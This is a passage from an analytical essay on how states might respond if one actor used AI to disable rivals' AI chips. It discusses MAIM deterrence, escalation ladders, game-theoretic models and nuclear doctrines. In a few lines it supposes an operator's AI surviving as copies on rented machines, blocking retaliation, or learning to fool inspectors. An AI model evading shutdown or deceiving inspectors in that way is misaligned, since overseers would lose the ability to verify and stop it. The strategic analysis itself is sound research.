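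In the operation, A sabotages B, and B must decide whether to accept the loss, as the United States must in Delaney's last claim. Delaney thinks a government would probably prefer a settlement that let both countries survive, since its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world with AI. But hawks might treat a settlement as weakness, and leaders might think the saboteur was bluffing about going further.

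Delaney also thinks the victim would find it easier to back down if the saboteur limited its own AI development. A saboteur that attacked its rival's program while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke escalation. This is a serious problem for A, which plans to halt everyone else's AI and keep its own running.

### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

Sabotage can't deter a project that nobody notices. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centers are easy to count but may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed much less computing power than its American rivals because of better algorithms, which spy satellites can't detect. A breakthrough might also come too fast for anyone to respond, or in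 one of a dozen laboratories that intelligence services weren't watching closely.

Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack for no reason. Or it might miss a new design and do nothing until it was too late. Each side also knows that the other might attack by mistake, which gives it a reason to attack first. Spying could make this worse, because an agent who monitors a rival's progress can also steal the research.

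Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say MAIM would help by encouraging states to accept inspections and other forms of verification. The first point seems right, but it only shows that MAIM doesn't cause the problem. Deterrence still requires the saboteur to know when to act, and states would have to build the inspection system while already afraid of one another.

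Critics also say that nobody knows which activity would trigger an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an intelligence recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Delaney says a leading country could expand its computing power and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

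In reply to Abecassis, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, and that inspections would let states set earlier limits if necessary. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. That example is weaker than it looks, since rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons. Delaney gives a better example. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably send more drones if it knew that no NATO country would shoot them down.

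RAND's objection concerns the leader's incentives. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues argue, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope. Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100, halting is worth 0, and an unsuccessful race wastes 10. Even with a 90% chance of sabotage, racing has an expected value of (0.1 × 100) − (0.9 × 10) = 1, slightly more than halting. To deter this leader, the saboteur would have to threaten something worse than destroying the program, and the leader would have to believe the threat.

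Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it doesn't stop the race. The leader would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might avoid the research methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. They add that no state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected such a strong response. But the spending on protection would also make the leader's AI harder to sabotage, and a rival that expects this may want to attack sooner.

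Peter Wildeford and Delaney have also objected that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and known attacker that nuclear deterrence has. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM needs neither. They argue that under MAIM a state disrupts a project before it becomes a threat, rather than striking back after an attack as in nuclear deterrence, and that a leader who fears sabotage may hold back even if nobody could identify the saboteur.

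This treats retaliation as a tool of the saboteur and leaves out retaliation by the victim. A state that had lost a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars would look for the culprit, and Delaney expects fear of that state's response to be one of the main things deterring China from sabotage. Rehman and colleagues likewise warned that a premature attack based on bad intelligence could escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that it could, and want states to begin with mild sabotage and increase its severity gradually, so that each side has time to negotiate.

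The remaining dispute is over who the aggressor would be. Critics at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits the state trying to dominate everyone else, and that its bid could be considered an act of war. Current law gives them little support, because building a powerful technology isn't an armed attack. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger, just as nuclear deterrence came to be accepted though it would have sounded absurd in 1930.

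### Would a surprise operation be part of MAIM?

The operation reverses the roles in MAIM, where lagging states sabotage the leader to stop it from becoming dominant. Here the leader sabotages the lagging states, and is likely to become dominant as a result, whatever its motive. A might say that it was only preventing a dangerous race, but B would see the kind of bid for power that MAIM was supposed to prevent.

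A surprise attack also defeats the purpose of the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to say roughly what they won't tolerate, talk continually, and escalate in steps. A company that disabled 60% of B's chips without a warning or a demand would have given B no chance to change its behavior. MAIM is also a theory about states, which have embassies and something to lose, and it applies less well to a company that its own government may not control.

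If MAIM worked as intended, rival states would notice A's AI becoming dangerous and disrupt it before the operation could take place. A successful operation would be evidence that their intelligence services had missed the danger or that the threat of disruption hadn't deterred the operator. B's next step under MAIM would still be to disable A's AI, if it could.

States could come to accept milder sabotage, as they more or less accept spying. A few spoiled training runs on each side each year, with no deaths or public accusations, might become a normal part of the rivalry. Variant 1 would fit this pattern if it was small, if B could do the same to A, and if B believed it could still catch up. An attack on most of B's frontier training would fail the last condition. If states got used to minor sabotage, an operator might also find it easier to begin a major operation unnoticed, because B would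 take the first failures for the usual harassment.

### The CNAS study and the reaction in China

American policy analysts have begun to discuss something close to the operation, with the United States as the state that intervenes. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how that would affect the United States and China. It does not forecast when AGI will arrive.

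One of its nine recommendations is that the US government run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others are to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels on AI with China and American allies. The executive summary doesn't mention military strikes. The proposed exercise resembles the games that Smith and colleagues ran at RAND in 2025, but would start from the question of intervention.

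Press coverage concentrated on bombing. Wilkins (2026) opened *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* by summarizing the idea as flattening China's data centers. The passages he quotes from the study are more cautious. In them, a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack, and cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes went further at a public event a week after publication. According to press accounts of the event and the study, he said that agencies such as the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on data centers that train or run Chinese AGI, though he was asking officials to study that option rather than use it.

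Stokes suggests that a cyberattack might not bring large-scale retaliation, and the record of past hacking is consistent with that. But no attack in that record was meant to deprive a great power of a technology it considered decisive, which is the case he has in mind.

The CNAS study also questions the fear behind MAIM, arguing that AGI wouldn't automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not treat it as the central aim. If Chinese leaders think this way, they would have less reason to sabotage an American project. They might also react more calmly to losing their own frontier AI, but probably not to losing 60% of their AI chips, which have many other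 uses.

Chinese media responded angrily. In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) accused Stokes of using a technology that doesn't exist yet to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think tank's report isn't US government policy, but said that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war. It also quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that an attack on Chinese data centers could start a war between two nuclear powers.

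The next day, a Shanghai AI researcher, Peng Jiahao, attributed the talk of attacks to American anxiety, according to the headline of 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a video report. These media comments are not statements of Chinese policy and don't show what China would do after an attack. They support part of Critch's warning, that the intention alone causes harm. Stokes had asked officials to study strikes, not to order them, yet Guancha described the idea as pushing technological competition to the brink of a shooting war, and it also condemned the talk of espionage.

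### A simple model of B's decision

Resistance and submission can both be sensible, depending on how strong the operator is. Suppose B is deciding whether to attack the operator. Let *p* be the chance that the attack succeeds in stopping it, and *V* the value to B of success. Let *D* be what B gains by deterring future attackers, even if this attack fails. The attack has a direct cost *C*, and there is a chance *q* that it brings a heavy counterblow, which would cost B a loss *L*. B should retaliate if

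*pV* + *D* > *C* + *qL*.

The numbers below are invented. *V* is 100, *D* is 10, *C* is 15 and *L* is 200, so B would lose twice as much from a heavy counterblow as it stands to gain.

| Case | *p* | *q* | Gain | Cost | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial operation, B acts at once | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60 | 35 | Retaliate |
| Partial operation, B waits | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30 | 35 | Hold back |
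| Overwhelming operation | 0.05 | 0.5 | 15 | 115 | Hold back |

B fights back after a partial operation, because it has a good chance of success and little to fear, but submits after an overwhelming one, when it has almost no chance and a great deal to fear. The forum commenters may have disagreed about whether the world would fight because they were picturing operators with different capabilities.

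The middle row matters most for the first days of a crisis. If the operator's AI is improving, or the operator is moving it to safer places, B's chance of success falls while B deliberates. With these numbers, retaliation stops being worthwhile once *p* drops below 0.25. B would want to act before then, but investigators have usually needed weeks or months to justify a formal accusation. If B is only 75% sure it has the right operator, the gain from acting at once falls from 60 to 47.5, before counting the harm of attacking someone innocent. That is still more than 35, so B might strike on evidence it would normally consider too weak.

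A large enough counterattack could easily reverse the result. In the partial case, retaliation is no longer worthwhile if *L* is greater than 450, or four and a half times what B would gain. Many governments would consider the loss of several cities far worse than that. A 10% risk of nuclear war might therefore deter B from an attack that would otherwise make sense.

But *q* should include only the risk that retaliation adds. If B's leaders believed that A would soon use its AI to overthrow them anyway, holding back wouldn't keep them safe. In the overwhelming case, if retaliation added nothing to the danger, the gain and the cost would both be 15, and B would be indifferent between submitting and fighting. An operator who wants B to submit therefore has to convince B that it will leave B alone afterwards.

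B could also rebuild in secret instead of attacking. Suppose that rebuilding has a 25% chance of restoring B's position, costs 10, adds nothing to deterrence, and carries a 2% risk of the counterblow. Its net gain is then 11 (25 minus 14), compared with 25 for retaliating at once. After a delay, retaliation has a net loss of 5, so rebuilding becomes the best choice if it is still possible. This may be the most likely response from a government that was too slow, too uncertain or too frightened to strike. Iraq rebuilt in secret after the attack on its Osirak reactor.

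### Why a promise might not help

A and B might fail to agree on an alternative to war, even if war would be terrible for both. A could promise to respect B's independence and share the benefits of its AI, but in 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why such promises can fail even when both governments are rational and well informed. One side will be stronger later, and nothing will then force it to keep its word. Fearon called this a commitment problem. In 2006 Robert Powell argued that large, rapid shifts of power lie behind many explanations of war that seem unrelated.

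Suppose A and B are in a dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today B has a 60% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 50 to B and 30 to A. A offers B 55 and keeps 45, which is better for both than war. But next year, when A's AI has improved, B will have only a 10% chance of winning, and fighting will be worth nothing to it. A could then take back B's whole share, and B would have no reason to resist. B foresees this, so it prefers to fight now for 50.

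Even if A is sincere today, B could still refuse, because it would have to trust every future government of A and possibly A's AI as well. The operation would make trust even harder, since A would be asking B to rely on A's restraint just after attacking it. Distrust may also have led A to attack in the first place, because an agreement would have looked worthless if A couldn't trust B's promise to stop building dangerous AI.

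To get around this, A would have to give B something A couldn't easily take back. Delaney suggests that the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build another AI without that rule. He doubts that a government would restrict itself so tightly, and finds it hard to imagine any commitment that would still bind a state once it had a decisive advantage. B would also need a way to check that A's AI had the rule. Replacing B's chips, or letting B's inspectors shut down A's AI, would be more convincing, but A would give up much of what the operation had achieved.

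### Anger, politics and error

The model treats B as one calm person, which leaves out some of the strongest pressures on a real government. People often accept a loss to punish someone who has treated them unfairly, even when they gain nothing by it. In the ultimatum game, a standard experiment, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many players reject small offers. A public that had lost its AI industry overnight, or seen people die in a blackout, might want retaliation whatever the consequences.

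B's leaders would also consider their own careers. In the delayed case, B falls only 5 short of having reason to retaliate. If doing nothing would hurt the president as much as a loss of 10 would hurt the country, for example because a general was ready to replace him, the president would be better off retaliating. But a leader whose voters feared nuclear war more than they resented the operation might hold back even when striking scored higher than doing nothing, and companies with business in A would probably lobby for a settlement.

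Error may be more dangerous than either, because B wouldn't know which row of the table applied. Retaliating at once gains 25 if the operation is partial and loses 100 if it is overwhelming. B should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the operator is overwhelmingly strong. An operator with a fairly weak AI could exploit this by bluffing. B's advisers would know that, so they might dismiss a truthful warning.

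## How would the conflict climb from one level of violence to the next?

In the simple model, State B chose once, between attacking the operator and holding back. A real government could start with a protest or a small reprisal, watch how State A reacted, and then decide whether to go further. Strategists call this process escalation, and since the 1960s they have often pictured it as a ladder whose rungs are increasingly violent steps. The ladder helps work out what B might do and how A might interpret it, but several features of the operation fit it badly.

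### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published the best-known escalation ladder, which has 44 rungs, in *On Escalation* (1965). According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), it runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to a "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal.

Kahn divided the rungs into seven groups, separated by six thresholds. The two sides cross these thresholds as they enter a real crisis, start to believe that nuclear war could happen, use nuclear weapons, attack each other's homelands, begin all-out war, and finally set out to destroy cities. A hobbyists' site, Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, reproduces his description of every rung. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counts almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons among the rungs, so Kahn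 says much less about the lower levels, where B would probably begin.

Kahn wanted to show that a crisis need not lead straight to total destruction, because leaders would have choices along the way. He meant the ladder as a "scenario generator", a way to list those choices and imagine how one might lead to another, rather than as a forecast. In a passage collected by the Hudson Institute, which he helped found, he says that many paths run from a minor crisis to all-out war and that no country has to follow any of them. He also suggested picturing an elevator in a seven-floor department store, where leaders can get off at any floor and choose from what it offers.

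Kahn thought that either side could usually win a limited conflict by trying harder, as long as the other side didn't match the increase. In his view, a government holds back mostly because it fears that its opponent will overreact, not because of the cost of the step itself. B could probably afford the missiles to destroy one of A's data centers, but it would worry much more about what A would do next.

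### Limits that both sides can see

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why some limits hold in war and others don't. Enemies can seldom negotiate limits openly, so each has to guess which ones the other will respect. They are most likely to settle on something simple and conspicuous, such as a border or a complete ban on nuclear weapons. Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who chose a maximum bomb size would match few others or none, because no one size stands out.

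By this reasoning, a rule against disabling more than 30% of a rival's AI chips would not work, because nobody could quickly count the broken chips and 30% is no more natural a limit than 35%. Rules against destroying hardware, attacking another country's territory or killing people are much easier to recognize. Variant 2 breaks the rule against destroying hardware and arguably the rule against attacking territory, but not the rule against killing people.

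B would therefore have a reason to respond visibly even if the response couldn't bring back any chips. Schelling argued that if the Soviet Union let an enemy cross its border without a dramatic response, it would be admitting that its territory was open to a gradually expanding war. If B did nothing, it would similarly be admitting that its data centers were open to gradually expanding attacks.

### Threats that leave something to chance

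B couldn't easily threaten to start a world war over its chips, because A wouldn't believe that B would destroy itself. But B could take steps that made a war more likely, even though neither side wanted one. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it. But the other may start rowing if the first begins to rock the boat.

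In one of Schelling's examples, a country bets that its enemy will give in early and exposes them both to a 1% risk of enormous disaster for each week that the enemy refuses to comply. The cumulative risk is about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year.

Schelling also distinguished threats meant to prevent an action from threats meant to compel one, and thought the second kind harder to make work. A state making the first kind can wait and leave the other side to decide whether to start a clash. A would be in that position after the operation, because it would only need B to refrain from rebuilding. B would want A to shut down its AI, so B would have to start hurting A and keep going until A complied. An embargo or a long series of cyberattacks suits that purpose better than a single dramatic attack.

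### Two ladders for attacks on AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder for MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). It starts with spying on a rival's AI developers, then moves to covert sabotage, such as stealing a model or secretly spoiling its training, and then to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. The next step is physical attacks on the same targets. The highest steps are attacks on many data centers at once and threats against things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyber weapons partly to avoid such attacks.

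They also want each side to know the escalation ladder in advance. If both understand that a cyberattack on a data center is a response to a dangerous AI project, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. It is disputed whether such threats would deter anyone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), gives a similar list: cyberattacks, corrupting models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centers or the supply chains for AI chips. It advises against large jumps in severity and recommends that states explain which violations would bring which response. It suggests that a state might show beforehand that its strikes would hit data centers, not cities. But it leaves the escalation ladder as an open question, including which actions each provocation would permit.

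### A ladder for State B

Both of these lists describe how a state might stop a rival's project. B would be retaliating after losing its own project, so its escalation ladder should also include diplomatic and trade measures. The version below assumes that A's government ordered variant 2 and that B knows it. The reactions are conjecture.

| B's step | What B hopes to gain | How A may read it | What pushes the conflict higher |
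|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | Allies, and time to investigate | B is weak or undecided | A denies everything; B's public demands more |
| Sanctions and export bans | Slower growth for A's AI, and something to trade away later | Tolerable, unless A runs short of chips | They take months, and A's AI keeps improving |
| Covert cyber reprisal | A delay to A's AI without a public confrontation | An ordinary fault, or preparation for a bigger attack | A finds the intruder, or B sees no effect |
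| Open cyberattack on the operator | A shutdown of the AI, and proof that B will fight | An attempt to disarm A before a military attack | A's AI blocks the attack and A hits back |
| Attack on the operator's power supply | A longer shutdown | An attack on civilians, if homes lose power too | People die |
| Strike on the operator's data centers | Destruction of the machines that run the AI | An armed attack on A's homeland | A strikes B's missile bases, or the AI survives elsewhere |
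| Wider war | A's surrender of the AI, or its defeat | A fight for survival | Each side fears losing any weapon it doesn't use first |

The covert reprisal won't put pressure on A if A takes the damage for a fault, because A won't know that B wants anything. B could privately admit what it had done, but A could then fix the weakness B had exploited and use the admission against B. Barnett and Scher also ask whether repeated sabotage is possible, since each side strengthens its defenses as it continues. B might use up its best cyberattacks within a few weeks and have only physical ones left.

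Attacking a data center's power supply could easily be worse than bombing the data center, though it may look milder. If a site in A shares its electricity with a city, B could kill people in A by cutting the power, even if nobody had yet died in B. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities, which would reduce this risk for new sites but not for existing ones.

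A strike on the data centers is the step most likely to stop the AI, but B couldn't be sure it would work. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a copy might be running on rented machines in another country. To be confident, B would have to hit many sites, perhaps in several countries, which would already put it close to a wider war.

The gradual escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would also warn A at each step, so B might skip the milder steps if it thought that only a strike would work. B would then not find out whether A would have settled for less.

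### Where the ladder breaks down

The operation starts near the top of the escalation ladder. Disabling 60% of the chips in two countries is an attack on many data centers at once, which Hendrycks and colleagues place above a physical strike on a single site. If B retaliated in kind, it would skip most of the steps on its own ladder. If it started with a protest, its public and its allies might see that as surrender.

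The operation is also hard to place on the ladder, because its methods and results fit different rungs. Kahn put clandestine acts that harm a rival at rung 8. He put attacks on expensive installations in the enemy's homeland, such as bridges and dams, at rung 28, well above the first deliberate use of nuclear weapons. Variant 2 is as secret as the acts at rung 8, but its damage is more like that at rung 28. A could sincerely think it had done something fairly mild while B thought A had nearly started a war.

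Governments may disagree just as much about B's response. Kahn ranked a provocative break in diplomatic relations at rung 10, above clandestine violence. But when Albania broke off relations with Iran over a cyberattack in 2022, nobody treated that as a step toward war. Kahn ranked a worldwide embargo at rung 20, above a large conventional war. B might impose a chip embargo because it seemed safer than hacking, while A might see it as an attempt to strangle its economy. Kahn devoted a chapter of the book to the metaphor's defects, including the possibility that Soviet leaders might not rank the rungs as Americans did.

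If A attacked several states, each would escalate separately. C might still be discussing sanctions when B launched its first cyberattack, and A might blame C for it. A couldn't end the conflict by settling with B alone. More victims also make it more likely that at least one of them bombs A. Suppose a worldwide operation hits five states and each has a 10% chance of bombing A in the first week. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. They probably wouldn't decide independently, since each would prefer that another take the risk, but one strike might encourage the rest.

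If the operator is a private company, it has no ambassador to expel and no army to put on alert, so it has no place on the escalation ladder. A's government might even welcome sanctions against the company, or quietly help B's hackers. But a missile that hit the company's data center would land in A, so A's government would enter the conflict when B was already bombing its territory, without having taken, or perhaps wanted, any of the earlier steps.

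### Sudden jumps

Rebecca Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, argues that the escalation ladder is the wrong picture for modern crises because it assumes that states respond in proportion and share the same ideas about deterrence. She instead compares escalation to travel through a wormhole, a shortcut through space. Two states competing through hacking and propaganda, well below the level of open war, could suddenly find themselves in a crisis between nuclear powers without passing through the levels between.

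She gives several reasons to expect this. Rivals have no common understanding of how serious the newer tactics are. States increasingly use the same satellites, communications and warning systems for conventional and nuclear war, so an attack on these systems in a conventional war may look like preparation for a nuclear one. During the Cold War, the superpowers generally avoided attacking each other's homelands and fought through other countries, but digital attacks hit homelands directly. The people and programs that carry out these attacks may also be harder to control than Cold War guerrillas were.

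The operation has most of these features. Some of the disabled chips in B might process satellite images or help to run its air defenses. B's generals would then lose some of their ability to see what was happening just as the country lost its AI industry, and they might reasonably suspect that an attack was coming. A forged video of A's leader announcing an attack could be enough to make them act before anyone checked it.

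Hersman's evidence is mostly examples and reasoning, and one of her examples can be read as a case of either rapid escalation or restraint. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir. Twelve days later India bombed what it said was a terrorist base in Pakistan, and Pakistan then sent aircraft to bomb Indian-held territory and shot down an Indian jet. The two nuclear powers had bombed each other's territory within two weeks of the terrorist attack, but they stopped within days, and Pakistan returned the captured pilot. India claimed that it had shot down a Pakistani F-16, American officials said that none was missing, and each public could believe that its own side had won. Hersman calls a victory of this kind borrowed time, but B and A might still welcome the delay.

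### Where the conflict could stop

Kahn pointed out that one side can start a quarrel but it usually takes both to end it. He added that a pause isn't always a friendly gesture. After defeating France in 1940, Hitler avoided provoking Britain in the hope that the British would lose interest in fighting. If A paused after the operation, B would have to wonder whether A was finished or only waiting.

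B could make the conflict easier to stop by saying what it wanted. If B announced that it would attack only the computers running the operator's AI, and stop once they were off, A would know how to end the attacks and would have less reason to fear an invasion. If B also demanded that A's government resign, A would have much less reason to comply. A could declare limited aims too, but B would have little reason to believe it.

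A would therefore need to prove that the operation was over. Inspectors could confirm that a particular data center was switched off, but it would be much harder to show that no copy of the AI was running elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's data center and report only whether it complied with an agreement, without revealing its secrets. They call the idea speculative, and B would hardly trust an inspector that A's AI might have learned to fool.

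Compensation helped settle one serious incident between nuclear powers. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said it was a mistake. China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in Chinese cities. By the end of the year, the United States had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building, and China had agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American property. On the ladder above, China never went far beyond protest. But the United States had apologized and gained nothing from the bombing, whereas A would still have its lead, and B's chips would cost more than a thousand times as much as the embassy.

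A could also hand its AI to a third party. Iran did something similar in December 2015, when it shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia under its nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers. But a model, unlike uranium, can be copied, so A could hand over one copy and keep another. Handing over the chips would be more convincing because A couldn't quickly duplicate them. A and B would still have to find a custodian that neither feared, and that custodian would control the most powerful AI in the world. A shared off switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention briefly, might be easier to accept, since either side could shut the AI down and A wouldn't have to give it away.

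### The US–China incident channel

All of these settlements require the governments to talk, possibly within hours. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Lim and Kok (2026) wrote in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the system would cover incidents that threaten national security, and that mistrust remains an obstacle.

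Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. The White House said the two countries would set up the channel and begin a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with another high-level exchange by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). But the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On November 10, Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

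Bessent wants a channel through which each side can promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This would help most if a private company in A carried out the operation, because A's government could immediately tell B that it had not ordered the attack and was trying to stop it. A government that had ordered the attack would be very unlikely to send a warning, but it might use the channel afterwards to say that the operation was over.

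Crisis calls between governments also work only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense ministry declined a call from the American defense secretary.

Such a channel may be useful even before anyone uses it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Kahn used to ask his audiences what the president would do if a Soviet attack destroyed New York. By 1965 the overwhelming majority said that he should get on the hotline. Kahn thought that five years earlier most would have chosen a massive response, and he credited the change to years of public discussion, both serious and fictional. These were lecture audiences, not governments, but their answers suggest that people can learn to expect leaders to talk before they retaliate.

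### Would prior authorization help?

B might respond differently if it had agreed to the rules beforehand. Barnett and Scher ask whether states should write their red lines on AI into international agreements, and they would prefer a coordinated halt to a world of mutual threats. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft of such an agreement. Members would accept limits on AI development and inspections of their chips. If someone seemed about to build superintelligence anyway, members could take protective action, which might include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The other members would promise not to retaliate against action that followed the rules.

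If B had joined, its government would find it much harder to call an authorized strike an act of war. It could also shut down the forbidden project, and the strikes would then have to end. A's surprise attack gives B no such way out. But B would also have been entitled to warnings, and the members would have to aim at the dangerous project rather than at 60% of the country's AI chips. So an authorized operation would probably provoke less retaliation partly because it would do much less damage.

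Iraq is a rough comparison, because Israel's unauthorized raid on the Osirak reactor had not ended Iraq's nuclear program. In 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up the program, and UN inspectors dismantled it despite years of obstruction. International authority made the inspections possible, but Iraq had also just lost a war, whereas B would not have lost one.

The promise not to retaliate would be least reliable when it was most needed. B might have joined the agreement while it was behind in AI and changed its mind once it was ahead, or it might insist that the evidence against its project was false and that its rivals were using the agreement to cripple it. If B had never joined, the agreement wouldn't bind it. The Security Council could authorize force against a state outside the agreement, unless that state had a veto. B would then face a group of hostile governments instead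 of one, which might persuade it to give in sooner or convince it that it had nobody left to bargain with.

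## Could retaliation become nuclear?

No government has said it would use nuclear weapons over lost computers, but several have published conditions for nuclear use that are broad enough to cover an attack like variant 2. State B could also use nuclear weapons without having planned to. The operation might damage systems that B's nuclear forces also rely on, or convince B's leaders that State A will soon be able to disarm B. A strike on a data center might grow into a general war, or somebody might make a mistake.

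### What nuclear states have said

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the first Trump administration said it would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on the civilians or infrastructure of the United States and its allies, and attacks on nuclear forces or their command and warning systems. A leaked draft had also mentioned attacks "in space and cyber space", according to Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018). The Pentagon cut that line but left the list open-ended, so a cyberattack could still qualify.

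In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration replaced this wording with "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". It considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but decided against it. A Pentagon official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy* confirmed that the department had given no examples of such attacks and said the bar for a nuclear response was "very high".

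The second Trump administration has not written a formal posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the Senate in March 2026 that the first Trump term's declaratory policy was "very good", according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that he and the head of Strategic Command confirmed in August that the policy would not change. Colby's praise suggests the 2018 wording is the better guide.

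Russia lowered its stated threshold for using nuclear weapons in November 2024. Its 2020 principles allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the existence of the state was in danger. The revised version, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. This condition applies only to attacks with conventional weapons, and Russia has not said whether an AI working through a network counts as a conventional weapon. A separate condition allows nuclear use if damage to state or military infrastructure would disrupt a nuclear response. Russia also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which would matter if A acted through a small partner.

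China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and restated the policy in November 2025. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear response to all three variants. But Chinese strategists have debated whether it would still hold after a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces, and the Pentagon expects China's growing arsenal to give it the option of limited first use.

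France threatens a nuclear response to a state's aggression, "whether nuclear or otherwise", against its vital interests, which it deliberately leaves undefined. It may first fire a single nuclear warning shot. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that keep to its terms. But it may review that promise if "emerging technologies", which could clearly include very powerful AI, come to rival weapons of mass destruction.

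The table applies three of these policies to the operation, assuming that A's government ordered it. The entries are judgments, because no government has faced such a case.

| If B were | Variant 1: corrupted training | Variant 2: destroyed chips | Variant 3: fatal blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Poor fit | Arguable, as an attack on infrastructure | Better fit, especially with many deaths |
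| Russia | Poor fit | Arguable if the loss threatened sovereignty or hampered nuclear forces | Much the same, since deaths alone don't meet the test |
| China | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

A government doesn't have to use nuclear weapons when an attack meets its published conditions for using them. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit nuclear-capable bombers at several Russian air bases. Russia could have argued that this met its condition covering attacks that disrupt its ability to respond with nuclear weapons, but it retaliated with conventional missiles and drones. Governments write these policies mainly to deter enemies, and they keep them vague partly so that they can choose not to act.

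### Damage to systems shared with nuclear forces

An operator could accidentally destroy something that B's nuclear forces use, and might not even know it had. Acton (2018) argued in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten satellites, radars and communication links that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. This overlap is usually called "entanglement", a term that also covers missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.

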